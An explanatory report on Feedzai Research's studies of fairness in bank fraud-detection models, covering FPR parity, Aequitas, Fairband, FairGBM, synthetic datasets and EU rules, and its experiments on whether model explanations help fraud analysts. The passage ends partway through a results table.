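# Pedro Bizarro and Feedzai Research on fair, explainable and accountable machine learning for fraud detection

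## How the group began and why it says fairness matters

Feedzai is a Portuguese company that sells fraud-detection software to banks. Pedro Bizarro, who founded it with Nuno Sebastião and Paulo Marques, is its chief science officer and manages its research department, which works on AI, data visualisation and computer systems. Since 2019 a team in that department has studied whether fraud models lead banks to block some groups of honest customers more often than others. It has also studied whether explanations help the analysts who review suspicious cases, and which cases a bank should leave to a person. Feedzai's own staff produced most of the evidence, often using client data that outsiders cannot inspect.

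### How a bank screens for fraud

A fraud model scores a payment or an application using what the bank knows about it, such as the amount, the device or the age of an email address. A higher score means stronger suspicion of fraud. The bank typically sets two cut-offs and automatically approves cases below the lower one and refuses those above the upper one. A human analyst decides the cases in between, which form the review band. Widening the band takes more of the analysts' time. Lowering the upper cut-off stops more fraud but also refuses more honest people.

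That trade-off can be measured with recall, the share of fraud that the bank catches, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of legitimate customers that it wrongly treats as fraudsters. Banks commonly fix the FPR and try to raise recall. *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a client that wants the highest recall available at an FPR of 3%.

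The harm from a wrongful refusal depends on what the bank refused. Someone whose card payment fails can often pay another way. The stakes are higher with account-opening fraud, in which a criminal uses a stolen or invented identity to open an account and use up its credit line. An honest applicant whom the bank mistakes for such a criminal gets neither the account nor the credit, and Cruz and colleagues call this service essential for economic well-being and social mobility. The bank also loses a customer. Missed fraud shows up later as a loss, but a rejected applicant has no chance to prove the suspicion wrong, so a bank's records tend to undercount wrongful refusals.

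### Saleiro's team and its partners

Pedro Saleiro led the new team, called FATE for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. *Pedro Saleiro*, a 2019 speaker profile from the German programming conference PyCon DE, described FATE as a new research group. Saleiro had been a postdoctoral researcher with Rayid Ghani at the University of Chicago, where he worked on data projects for governments and nonprofits and helped write Aequitas, an open-source toolkit for detecting bias in models. Feedzai's fairness work therefore started from a method built for public policy, where the usual question is whom the state helps or punishes.

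The other academic partners are Portuguese. Carlos Soares of the University of Porto co-authored the 2021 fairness paper, and João Gama, also of Porto, co-authored the paper on the group's first experiment on explanations. Mário Figueiredo of Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon has worked with the group on dividing cases between models and analysts, and holds a machine learning professorship that Feedzai sponsors. Public money has paid for part of the research. Cruz and colleagues credit the CAMELOT project, which the funding programmes COMPETE 2020 and NORTE 2020 and Portugal's national science foundation co-financed under the CMU-Portugal partnership with Carnegie Mellon.

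By November 2026, Feedzai reported on its research page that it had more than 50 peer-reviewed papers, more than 100 patents and ten open-source packages with over a million combined downloads. Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a package. The packages include Aequitas, though Feedzai acknowledges on the same page that the Data Science for Social Good Foundation started it.

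### FPR parity and the Aequitas toolkit

An overall error rate can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose a bank's model screens applications from 10,000 younger and 2,000 older people, all of them legitimate, and refuses 400 of the younger applicants and 200 of the older ones. It has wrongly refused 600 of 12,000 people, a false positive rate of 5%, so it passes if the bank's limit is 5%. But the rate is 4% for younger applicants and 10% for older ones, so a legitimate older applicant is two and a half times as likely to be refused as a younger one.

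This bank fails FPR parity, the standard that legitimate people in every group should face the same chance of a wrongful refusal. Some papers call it predictive equality. Feedzai's researchers usually express it as a ratio, the lowest group rate divided by the highest. An equal model scores 1, and the one in this invented example scores 0.4. The ratio doesn't measure how high the rates are, so the bank could reach parity by refusing 600 more legitimate younger people. A fairness target therefore also needs a cap on the overall FPR. At a cap of 5%, parity means 500 wrongful refusals among the younger applicants and 100 among the older. The total stays at 600, but 100 of the refusals shift from the older group to the younger.

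Aequitas finds such gaps using the model's decisions, the true outcomes, and a protected attribute, meaning a personal characteristic, such as age or gender, that should not lead to worse treatment. It calculates the error rates for each group and compares them with those of a reference group. Feedzai released a newer version, Aequitas Flow, in February 2024, according to Feedzai Research's *News* page, and a journal accepted the accompanying paper that August. Aequitas Flow also lets researchers experiment with methods for reducing bias.

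The toolkit comes with a "fairness tree", a series of questions for choosing among the many possible metrics. Bizarro showed it in a keynote in Lisbon in November 2025, *Responsible AI & The TRUST Framework*. The user first decides whether the intervention is punitive, meaning it could hurt people, or assistive. Refusing an account is punitive. The user then decides whose treatment matters most. If it is everyone in a group, honest or not, the metric is the number of false positives relative to the size of the group. If it is the people the bank refused, the metric is the false discovery rate, the share of refusals that fall on honest applicants. If it is people who did nothing to warrant a refusal, the metric is FPR parity, which fits account opening. The tree makes the choice explicit but leaves it to the user, and a bank, its regulator and a refused applicant could each answer the second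 question differently.

They cannot simply ask for everything at once. Suppose the invented bank has reached parity at 5%, and that alongside its honest applicants there are 100 fraudsters in the younger group and 60 in the older. Suppose too that it catches half of them in each group, so that recall is equal as well. It has then refused 550 younger people, of whom 500 were honest, and 130 older people, of whom 100 were honest. The false discovery rate is 91% for the young and 77% for the old. In general, if *p* is the share of fraudsters in a group, *f* the FPR and *r* the recall,

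false discovery rate = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *rp*].

With the same *f* and the same *r* in both groups, the false discovery rate still changes with *p*. The bank could equalise the two false discovery rates only by giving up equal FPR or equal recall, unless it made no false refusals. Bizarro claimed more broadly on the slides that several fairness metrics cannot be optimised at once when the underlying rates differ. That goes a little too far, since the bank in the example does equalise two of them, though not all three.

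Bizarro argued in the keynote that deleting the protected attribute, a common response to these problems, makes matters worse because no one can then measure the bias. Other columns can stand in for the missing one. Years at the current address, for instance, go up with age, and a model trained on them can reproduce much of the gap. Without a record of age, the bank in the example would see only its overall 5%. The argument supports keeping the attribute for audits, which doesn't require giving it to the model when it scores an applicant. Cruz and colleagues consider it a drawback that some bias-correction methods need the attribute at the moment of decision, since companies would have to ask every client about ethnicity or religion.

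### The reasons Feedzai gives

Feedzai (2021) explained its motives in a press release on 17 March 2021 for Fairband, a method for finding less biased models during development. It pointed to reports of racial and gender discrimination by AI in criminal justice, healthcare and lending, and to the risk that banks would deny services disproportionately by race, age, place of residence or job. It added that the pandemic had made access to banking more important as payments went digital, and complained of a lack of regulation. Bizarro described AI bias as one of the biggest problems of the era and as a matter of "close public scrutiny". Feedzai partly blamed model builders, who it said assume that fairness requires a large loss of accuracy, or insist that any bias is in the data and not the model. It also announced that a patent was pending and that Fairband would be available to customers in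 the second quarter of 2021.

Four years later, the emphasis had moved towards trust. In March 2025 Feedzai launched the TRUST framework, a set of principles for companies that build with generative AI. Finextra, a financial-technology news site, carried the press release unedited as *Feedzai unveils trust framework for responsible AI*. The letters then stood for Transparent, Robust, Unbiased, Safe & Secure, and Tested. "Transparent" covers explaining decisions, recording where data came from, and telling people when they are dealing with AI. "Robust" means steady results when conditions change. "Unbiased" covers equal treatment, diverse teams and periodic reviews, and "Safe & Secure" covers data protection and system availability. "Tested" includes checks at every stage, as well as savings in cost and energy.

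By the November keynote, "Unbiased" had become "Universal" and "Safe & Secure" had become "Secure". The "Universal" heading still covered fairness and regular audits, and added accessibility for people with disabilities. Ahead of the framework, Bizarro also asked whether the problem needs AI at all and whether a simpler approach centred on people would be enough.

Bizarro gave three reasons for caring about trust in that talk. The first was demand. He cited survey figures, including one that 75% of American and British consumers would not buy from an organisation they do not trust with their personal data. (That survey was about privacy, and people's views on unequal refusals may be quite different.) The second was that AI is becoming a commodity. By Feedzai's own benchmarks its cost had fallen 150-fold in two years, so a vendor needs something else to stand out. The third was that fairness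 no longer requires giving up performance, a claim that depends on the group's experiments with Fairband and FairGBM, its later fairness-aware training method. He did not list a legal duty among his reasons.

Bizarro traced the framework to complaints from clients. One was that a model was "much worse in some groups than in others" and that the client could not fix it. Others concerned unexplained scores, stale training data, useful data deleted for fear of leaks, and models that did well in development but poorly in production. According to the slides, these problems came from competitors' products, older suppliers and systems the banks had built themselves. The slides don't include the number of clients who complained, and only one of the five complaints is about groups, so they are better evidence of what Feedzai thinks will sell than of how widely banks worry about fairness.

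Feedzai is open about its commercial interest in fairness. Bizarro said at the launch of TRUST that the company had to "differentiate not just through technical capabilities but through responsibility and ethics", and also that adopting such a framework was the right thing to do. Feedzai's *Ethical AI Policy* presents measuring bias and training less biased models as functions of the company's product. Feedzai therefore gains when banks believe that bias is serious, that it is cheap to reduce, and that Feedzai knows how. Although this does not make the methods wrong, it does mean that the same organisation often chooses the data, runs the test and sells the result. The open-source code and public datasets matter mainly because they let other people check the work.

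### Whether regulation is a reason

Feedzai often presents its fairness work as preparation for regulation. In *FATE (Fairness and Transparency) Hits the Mainstream*, a 2023 article published by Holland FinTech on the British government's AI principles, the company advised banks to avoid discrimination partly because of the legal and reputational risk. It also promises in its ethics policy to align with the EU's AI Act, and Bizarro joined a panel on the Act in May 2024.

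Bizarro's fullest statement on regulation is a post on the Feedzai blog about the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023. In it, Bizarro favours rules for particular sectors, including finance, and warns against regulatory capture, in which a few large companies help to write rules that suit themselves. Bizarro was relieved that President Biden's executive order on AI had not banned open-source models, arguing that outsiders need access to check how a model behaves. Bizarro also criticises requirements based on model size, since developers could escape them by building smaller models, and wants start-ups, universities and the clients of AI companies to have a say. The post tells banks that following the rules can strengthen customers' trust. These views are consistent with the group's habit of publishing code, and they also suit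 Feedzai's interests as a specialist vendor far smaller than the companies Bizarro warns about.

The AI Act gives a vendor of fraud-detection software less reason to audit for bias than Feedzai's references to it suggest. The Act's heaviest duties, including detecting and correcting bias, apply to "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that qualify. Point 5(b), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, except those that detect financial fraud. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the exception applies only if fraud detection is the system's main intended use, a condition that the Irish law firm William Fry also stresses in *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*. A system that meets this condition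 stays outside point 5(b) even if a bank later uses its output in a credit assessment. The exception does not cover anti-money-laundering software, which Feedzai also sells, but such software falls outside point 5(b) anyway unless its maker links it to credit scoring.

The Commission published the guidelines as a draft in May 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. They do not bind courts, but on this reading an ordinary model for account-opening fraud is not high-risk under point 5(b), while a product that scored fraud and credit risk together might be.

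The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the exception unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changes other annexes but not Annex III, and delays the duties for systems on that list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), gives the amendment's number as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and its publication date as 24 July. A new Article 4a, which is relevant to fraud models, allows the makers and users of systems that are not high-risk to process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under tight safeguards. This removes one legal obstacle to the audits that Bizarro recommends, at least for attributes such as ethnicity and religion. (Age and gender are not in the EU's special categories of data.) The article also states that it creates no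 obligation to look for bias.

One can defend the regulatory motive without relying on the AI Act, because other EU law directly protects access to a bank account. The European Commission lists the provision of a bank account among essential private services, but notes that the list gives nobody a right to one. That right comes from the Payment Accounts Directive of 2014, which entitles consumers who live legally in the EU to a basic payment account. The directive also forbids banks to discriminate against applicants for any payment account on grounds that include sex, ethnic origin and age. A bank that wrongly refused older applicants two and a half times as often as younger ones could have to defend itself under that rule, and it would need an audit to discover the disparity.

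This is a good answer, but it has limits. The basic account does not have to include credit, and a bank must refuse an applicant if opening the account would break anti-money-laundering rules. The directive does not set an acceptable gap in error rates, so FPR parity is Feedzai's choice of standard. The duty falls on the bank, and it affects Feedzai only through what its customers ask for.

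## Training fraud models that treat groups more equally

### Fairband: choosing among ordinary models

Before training a fraud model, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the number and depth of its decision trees. They usually train many models with different hyperparameters and keep the one that performs best. Feedzai's first fairness method, Fairband, changes how they choose which model to keep.

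The idea came from observing that equally accurate models can differ widely in fairness. In *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) plotted thousands of models trained on Adult, a public dataset of American incomes. One model was 44.8% fairer than the most accurate one and only 0.8% less accurate.

Fairband scores every model by

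α × performance + (1 − α) × fairness,

where both measures run from 0 to 1 and α is the weight on performance. On bank data, performance means recall, and fairness means the FPR ratio. The search itself comes from Hyperband, an older method that saves computing time by spending little on each model at first. In one round it trains 81 settings on about 1% of the data, keeps the best 27 and trains them on 4%, then keeps 9, 3 and finally 1, which gets all the data. Other rounds start with fewer settings and more data, in case the small samples mislead. Hyperband tries about six times as many settings as a random search with the same budget. Its weak point is the assumption that a model that looks like the better compromise after a little training will still look better after a lot.

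A bank can set α itself or leave it to a variant called FB-auto, which uses

α = 0.5 × (average fairness − average performance) + 0.5.

If the models so far average 0.3 on fairness and 0.7 on recall, α drops to 0.3, and fairness counts for 70% of the score.

Cruz and colleagues tested the method in 2021 on more than 500,000 online applications to open accounts at a European bank. They capped the false positive rate (FPR) at 5% and aimed for equal FPRs across age groups. Ordinary Hyperband picked models with an average recall of 68.4% and an average FPR ratio of 0.35. FB-auto's models averaged 64.0% recall and an FPR ratio of 0.74. The paper describes this as a 111% gain in fairness with a 6% loss of performance.

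Those percentages are averages over 15 runs on the bank's data alone. The abstract mentions three public datasets just before giving the percentages, so a reader could easily take them for averages over all four datasets. The public datasets show a similar pattern. Their results work out to fairness gains of 68% to 147% and performance losses of about 5% to 7%. Performance there means precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct.

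The 6% is also relative. Recall fell by 4.4 percentage points, so 44 more of every thousand frauds went undetected, but the bank would have approved an average of 411 more accounts a month for legitimate older applicants. At a ratio of 0.74, one group's FPR is still about a third higher than the other's.

Much of the improvement came from the scoring rule. When the researchers used the same kind of score with plain random search, they found models with a ratio of 0.69 and a recall of 62.6%, not far behind FB-auto. But any such search can only select from the models that ordinary training produces.

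### FairGBM: putting fairness into the training

*FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022), which the group presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023, changes the training itself. It modifies LightGBM, Microsoft's popular program for training gradient-boosted decision trees. These models combine many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it.

To fit the next tree, the program calculates how much the model's loss would change if each applicant's score moved slightly. The FPR depends on how many legitimate applicants score above the cut-off, so moving one applicant's score from 0.30 to 0.31 usually doesn't change it, while moving a legitimate applicant's score across the cut-off makes it jump. Its slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump, so the program can't use it to fit the next tree.

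FairGBM therefore replaces the count with a smooth quantity. For each legitimate applicant it takes

log(1 + e^f),

where *f* is the model's score expressed as the log-odds of fraud. This is close to zero when the model is confident that the applicant is honest, and it grows steadily with suspicion. Its slope is e^f / (1 + e^f), which is just the score turned back into a probability, so the honest people whom the model suspects most get the largest corrections.

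Averaging this quantity within each group gives a group loss. The fairness constraint is that, for every group,

largest group loss − this group's loss ≤ tolerance.

FairGBM gives each group a multiplier, which starts at zero and sets how heavily a breach of that group's constraint counts in training. It then alternates between two steps. First, it fits a tree to reduce the prediction loss plus the weighted breaches, using the smooth group losses. Then it raises each multiplier in proportion to that group's breach, using the actual FPRs because this step doesn't need a slope.

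Suppose that the older group's FPR is 10% and the younger group's is 4%, with no tolerance and a multiplier step of 1. The older group has the largest rate, so its own breach is zero and its multiplier stays at 0. The younger group's breach is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06, and its multiplier rises from 0 to 0.06. The next tree then tries to reduce

prediction loss + 0.06 × (older group's loss − younger group's loss).

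The older group's loss has a plus sign and the younger group's has a minus sign, so the tree can reduce the constraint term by lowering the scores of honest older people or by raising those of honest younger people. The constraint treats making the younger group worse off as equivalent to making the older group better off, and only the prediction loss discourages raising the younger group's scores. If the gap persists, the multiplier keeps growing, which increases the pressure to change scores. Because each loss is a group average, the pressure on an individual's score also depends on the size of the group. With 10,000 younger and 2,000 older applicants, it is five times as strong for an older person as for a younger one with the same score.

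FairGBM enforces parity at a score cut-off of 0.5, and parity may disappear if a bank then moves the cut-off to reach its 5% FPR. The researchers solved this by also requiring an overall FPR of at most 5% during training, which shifts the scores so that 0.5 is the right cut-off.

They tested FairGBM on eight months of applications from a large European bank, training on six months, choosing models on the seventh and testing on the eighth. They trained 100 models with random hyperparameters for FairGBM and for ordinary LightGBM, and chose among them with Fairband's weighted score. The test results, averaged over repeated draws from those models, were as follows.

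| Weight on recall (α) | FairGBM: FPR ratio | FairGBM: recall | LightGBM: FPR ratio | LightGBM: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 66.6% | 0.36 | 67.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 65.9% | 0.67 | 61.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 64.7% | 0.78 | 55.8% |

The lower LightGBM rows show, in effect, the results of Fairband's strategy of picking the fairer of the ordinary models. At equal weights, FairGBM was fairer than the LightGBM model chosen this way and caught 8.9 percentage points more fraud. A competing method from Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit reached a ratio of 0.98 but caught only 24% of the fraud.

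On the five public datasets, which come from the US census, the aim was high accuracy with equal false negative rates for men and women. FairGBM gave the best compromise on two, income and employment, and tied with one or two Fairlearn methods on the other three. Training it took about twice as long as training LightGBM, but less than a tenth as long as training the strongest competitor. Feedzai published the code on non-commercial terms, so outsiders can test FairGBM but not freely build it into a product.

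### How the data make models unfair

Both methods aim to reduce unfairness, whatever its cause. Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) studied the causes in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*. They gave each applicant in real account-opening data an invented group label, A or B, so that they could control exactly how the groups differed. They then trained six kinds of ordinary model on ten random versions of each set-up.

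When the groups differed only in size, the models were fair on average. Individual models could still be quite unfair to either group, especially when one was very small, so a single audit might mislead in either direction.

When fraud was two or four times as common in group A, the models wrongly flagged a larger share of A's honest people (a higher FPR) and missed a smaller share of A's fraud. Much of this comes from the conflict between metrics described earlier. If two groups have equal recall and equal precision, a group with 2% fraud must have about twice the FPR of a group with 1%. Either hiding the group label from the model or equalising the fraud rates in the training data was enough alone to balance the error rates.

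Neither remedy worked when fraud was equally common in both groups but harder to recognise in A. The models then made more false positives and more false negatives in A, and hiding the protected attribute from them widened the FPR gap. Whether a model should see that attribute therefore depends on the type of bias. Pombal and colleagues left it to later research to determine how a bank could tell which type it has.

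The researchers also simulated wrong labels. If a bank records its refusals as fraud, it trains the next model on its own guesses. When they relabelled honest people in group A as fraudsters until the group's recorded fraud rate was twice that of group B, group A's false positive rate rose.

Outsiders could not repeat such experiments on a bank's private records. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues therefore published Bank Account Fraud, a set of six synthetic datasets of a million applications each, in *Turning the Tables* (NeurIPS 2022). They cut a real dataset down to 30 columns, added random noise, and grouped ages and incomes into bands. They then trained 70 generative adversarial networks, programs that learn to produce artificial rows resembling the originals, on this altered data. They kept the network whose output worked best for training and testing fraud models, and made sure no artificial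 row exactly matched a real one.

Older applicants make up 23% of the base dataset, and their fraud rate is 1.8%, compared with 0.9% for younger applicants. Jesus and colleagues suggest that criminals prefer to impersonate older people because banks give them larger credit lines. If so, honest older applicants are suspected partly because thieves prefer identities like theirs. The best-performing ordinary models had an FPR ratio of around 0.3 on this dataset, so they wrongly refused older applicants more than three times as often as younger ones.

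The other five datasets vary the bias. One shrinks the minority group to 10%, one makes fraud about five times as common in one group as in the other, and one makes fraud easier to detect in the majority group. The last two datasets contain a bias in the first six months that disappears in the final two months, which are normally used for testing. The best models on the base dataset were often not the best on these five. This is a difficulty for methods, such as Fairband, that pick a model by its fairness on past data.

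The synthetic data are also harder to learn from than the real data. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best model caught 75.4% of fraud when the researchers trained and tested it on the bank's own data, but at most 56.0% on synthetic data. Jesus and colleagues advise against using models trained on the datasets to screen real applicants. The datasets are useful for comparing methods, but the results may not carry over to a particular bank.

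A later method, *Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024), tries to correct wrong labels in the training data. It trains an ensemble of models and finds recorded labels that strongly conflict with the ensemble's predictions. It flips the most doubtful labels first, but only where a flip brings the groups' fraud rates closer together. The researchers tested it on a fraud dataset whose labels they had deliberately corrupted. Models trained on the corrected labels scored on average 150% higher on demographic parity, a measure of how close the groups' flagging rates are, though some competing methods kept better predictive performance. The approach makes sense if the groups' fraud rates differ because of bad labels. But if criminals really do impersonate older people more often, it could relabel true frauds as legitimate.

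### Does fairness still cost performance?

The group's own results partly support Bizarro's claim that banks no longer have to choose between fairness and performance. In the FairGBM test, raising the FPR ratio from 0.36 to 0.80 lowered recall by 0.7 percentage points, a drop that was not statistically significant. A ratio of 0.80 just meets the "80% rule" of American employment law, which Pombal and colleagues used as their benchmark. So a bank that has never looked at fairness can probably make its model much fairer with little loss of recall.

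Going further does reduce performance. At a ratio of 0.90, FairGBM's recall was 2.6 points below that of the best ordinary models, and Fairband lost 4.4 points to reach 0.74. Jesus and colleagues note that a few points of performance often represent millions in fraud losses. The 0.80 is also an average with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, so a bank that trains one model could end up well below it. Bizarro's claim is a fair reply to people who expect a large loss of accuracy, but it is too strong as a general statement, and the bank evidence behind it covers only account opening and age.

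### The case for adjusting thresholds afterwards

André Cruz, the first author of Fairband and FairGBM, raised a more basic challenge after moving to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue that the simplest method is as good as any. A developer trains the most accurate model available without considering fairness, then sets a separate cut-off for each group. In the earlier example, the bank would raise the cut-off for older applicants until their FPR fell to 5%, and lower it for younger applicants until theirs rose to 5%.

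Feedzai's researchers had called this approach inherently sub-optimal because it corrects a biased model instead of learning a better one. Cruz and Hardt think earlier comparisons were unfair to it. Researchers had typically required exact equality from the threshold method but only approximate equality from the other methods, and they had often started from models of different quality. To account for the differences in quality, Cruz and Hardt chose new group cut-offs for each fairness-trained model purely for accuracy, a step they call unprocessing. This showed how good the underlying scores were, so they could compare all methods from the same starting point.

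They trained about 11,000 models on six datasets, using 20 combinations of algorithm and fairness method. FairGBM was one of the two best methods that act during training. Yet the single most accurate model, once its cut-offs were adjusted, matched or beat every other model, including FairGBM, at every level of fairness. A theoretical reason to expect this is that adjusting cut-offs is close to the best possible way of equalising error rates when a model's scores are close to the best possible estimates. Boosted trees probably produce such scores on tabular data.

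This is strong evidence, but it isn't conclusive for fraud detection. Cruz and Hardt used census and health survey data, measured accuracy, and equalised false positive rates (FPR) and true positive rates together across racial groups. A fraud team works with about 1% fraud and a fixed FPR, and usually wants only FPR parity. Also, on three of the five census datasets, the most accurate starting model came from a method designed for fairness rather than an ordinary one.

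Cruz and colleagues had already raised the main practical objection in 2021, that separate cut-offs require the protected attribute at the moment of decision. FairGBM needs it only in training, which is a serious advantage when the attribute is ethnicity or religion. This matters less for age, the attribute in Feedzai's own bank studies, because a bank normally knows an applicant's date of birth. Still, a bank using separate cut-offs openly refuses one person and accepts another with the same score because of their ages, which it may find hard to defend under anti-discrimination rules. FairGBM can also shift scores against the younger group, as the example showed, but less visibly.

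Where a bank can use the attribute, the threshold method is the natural baseline for FairGBM on fraud data. It is also easy to obtain, since Cruz and Hardt released it as a package called error-parity. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on bias-reduction methods, lists the package under the permissive MIT licence.

### An outside audit of card-fraud models

FPR parity measures only differences in wrongful blocking, but a model can also protect one group from fraud less well than another. Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues (2024) checked for both problems in *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models*. Most of them worked at Featurespace, another fraud-detection company, and the rest at the universities of Cambridge and Warwick. They trained LightGBM models on two synthetic datasets of card payments and compared the results for men and women. They did not test Feedzai's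 models.

With a single cut-off for everyone, set at five false alarms for each fraud caught, the models detected fraud about equally well for both sexes. The gap in false positive rates was significant only when the researchers divided it by the larger rate, which gives one minus Feedzai's FPR ratio. They counted anything above 0.05 as significant bias, so even FairGBM's ratio of 0.90 on bank data, which equals 0.10 on this measure, would fail by their standard.

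Then they gave men and women separate cut-offs, so that each group had the same low number of false alarms per fraud caught. The gap between the groups then appeared in how well they were protected, measured by the share of frauds caught and the share of fraud value caught. Leaving gender out of the model's inputs did not help, probably because other columns in the data revealed it.

The audit suggests that evening out false alarms across groups can leave one group less protected. This may hurt customers directly in card payments, while the bank bears the losses in account-opening fraud. But the main Fairband and FairGBM results report recall only for all applicants combined, so a bank could not tell from them whether a fairer model had become worse at stopping criminals who pose as older people.

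## Testing whether explanations help fraud analysts

Many fraud systems show analysts an explanation beside the model's score. Feedzai's researchers have built several kinds of explanation. In three experiments between 2021 and 2026, they tested whether such explanations lead to better decisions and found no reliable improvement.

### How the explanations work

The most common kind of explanation, feature attribution, lists how much each input raised or lowered the score. The standard way to calculate it uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game. Suppose a model's score for a payment is 0.10 before it receives any information about that payment. Adding only the fact that the amount is high raises the score to 0.30, adding only the fact that the device is new raises it to 0.20, and adding both raises it to 0.60.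 The amount adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.30. The device's Shapley value is 0.20, and the two values add up to the total rise of 0.50.

With *d* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

Σ [ |S|! (*d* − |S| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(S with *i*) − *v*(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S of other inputs and *v*(S) is the expected score when the model knows only those. The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so programs usually estimate the sum. They must also fill in the "unknown" inputs with something, and different choices give different explanations.

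*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to models that read a sequence of events, such as the logins and payments on a bank account. It replaces single inputs or whole events with average values and measures how the score changes. The median sequence in their data had about 139 events, too many to test every combination, so TimeSHAP treats old events with little joint effect as one. That cut the median to 14. In a model that detects account takeover, where a criminal gets into someone else's account, the latest event contributed 41% of the score on average. In one stolen account it contributed almost nothing, because the model had already responded to a change of settings, a login and a payment, a sequence that fraud analysts know well.

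Analysts tend to think in broader concepts, such as "suspicious device". Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, drew up a list of suspicious patterns with analysts and trained one network to predict both fraud and the patterns. Bento, Moreira and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptDistil*, kept the fraud model unchanged and trained a second network to imitate it. This network predicts which concepts are present and approximates the fraud model's score as a weighted sum of them. On a retailer's data, its scores differed from the fraud model's by an average of about 0.09 for a LightGBM model and 0.03 for a neural network, on a scale from 0 to 1.

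*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) added a graph of how the concepts affect one another. The graph can show, for example, that the lack of a good customer history makes other signs of fraud more likely. The most faithful version came within 0.01 of a neural network's scores, but it receives the score it is explaining as an input. Without that input, the average error was about 0.03. The method also assumes that the listed concepts cover everything the model relies on, which Moreira and colleagues call a strong assumption. Neither *DiConStruct* nor *ConceptDistil* measured whether analysts decide better with concepts, so the experiments below all concern feature attribution.

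### The 2021 experiment

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) proposed a procedure called XAI Test. Analysts first see only the data on each case, then the data and the model's score, and finally an explanation as well. Comparing the last two stages isolates what the explanation adds to the score.

Three professional analysts reviewed an online retailer's payments from the review band, sampled so that about half were fraud. Their explanations came from three methods: TreeSHAP, a fast way to calculate Shapley values for decision trees; TreeInterpreter, which adds up the changes in score along each tree's branches; and LIME, which fits a simple model to small variations of the case. Each explanation showed six of 111 inputs, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it.

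| What analysts saw | Cases | Accuracy | Recall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 s |

Jesus and colleagues treated differences as significant at the 0.10 level, which is looser than the usual 0.05. By that standard, the score made analysts faster (p < 0.01) and less accurate (p = 0.08). Analysts were also significantly faster with explanations than with data alone, but their accuracy did not differ significantly from either earlier stage. According to the abstract, all the explanations improved accuracy compared with the score alone, but chance could account for the improvement.

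The drop in accuracy is also smaller than it looks. Judging by the published error rates, fraud made up 46% of the cases in the data-only stage and 53% in the score stage. Analysts approved at least three-quarters of cases in both stages, so the higher share of fraud would by itself have led to more mistakes. Giving fraudulent and legitimate cases equal weight reduces the drop from 11 percentage points to about 7. The analysts also went through the stages in the same order, so practice may explain some of the extra speed.

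The methods often listed different inputs as important. When explaining the same scores, LIME and TreeInterpreter had on average only 23.5% of their listed inputs in common. LIME included one input in almost 90% of its explanations, and the analysts rated LIME the least helpful for deciding quickly.

### A more realistic test, with placebos

The group repeated the experiment with researchers at Carnegie Mellon, including Rayid Ghani. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) used the same retailer and analysts, but with cases the analysts had not seen before. Feedzai's *Publications* page lists the paper at the 2024 AAAI conference.

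This time 15% of the cases were fraud, matching the actual rate in the review band. Analysts reviewed 500 cases under each condition and could escalate doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The researchers also added two placebos that looked like explanations. One listed randomly chosen model inputs, and the other listed irrelevant facts such as the number of cents in the price.

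Accuracy counts a missed $2,000 fraud the same as a refused $20 sale, so Amarasinghe and colleagues measured the money lost. With their chosen costs, the measure, called Percent Dollar Regret, is

(3 × value of approved fraud + 0.8 × value of refused legitimate sales) / (4 × value of all legitimate sales).

A legitimate $100 sale counts as $400, because the customer will probably return and spend another $300. Refusing it costs $80 on average, because the retailer loses the sale half the time ($50) and the customer's future spending one time in ten ($30). Approving a $100 fraud costs $300, which includes penalties from card companies and the risk of attracting more criminals. The researchers assumed that senior analysts always decide correctly, and added ten minutes to the decision time for each escalation.

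| What analysts saw | Money lost | Average time | Accuracy | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 2.6% |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 1.2% |
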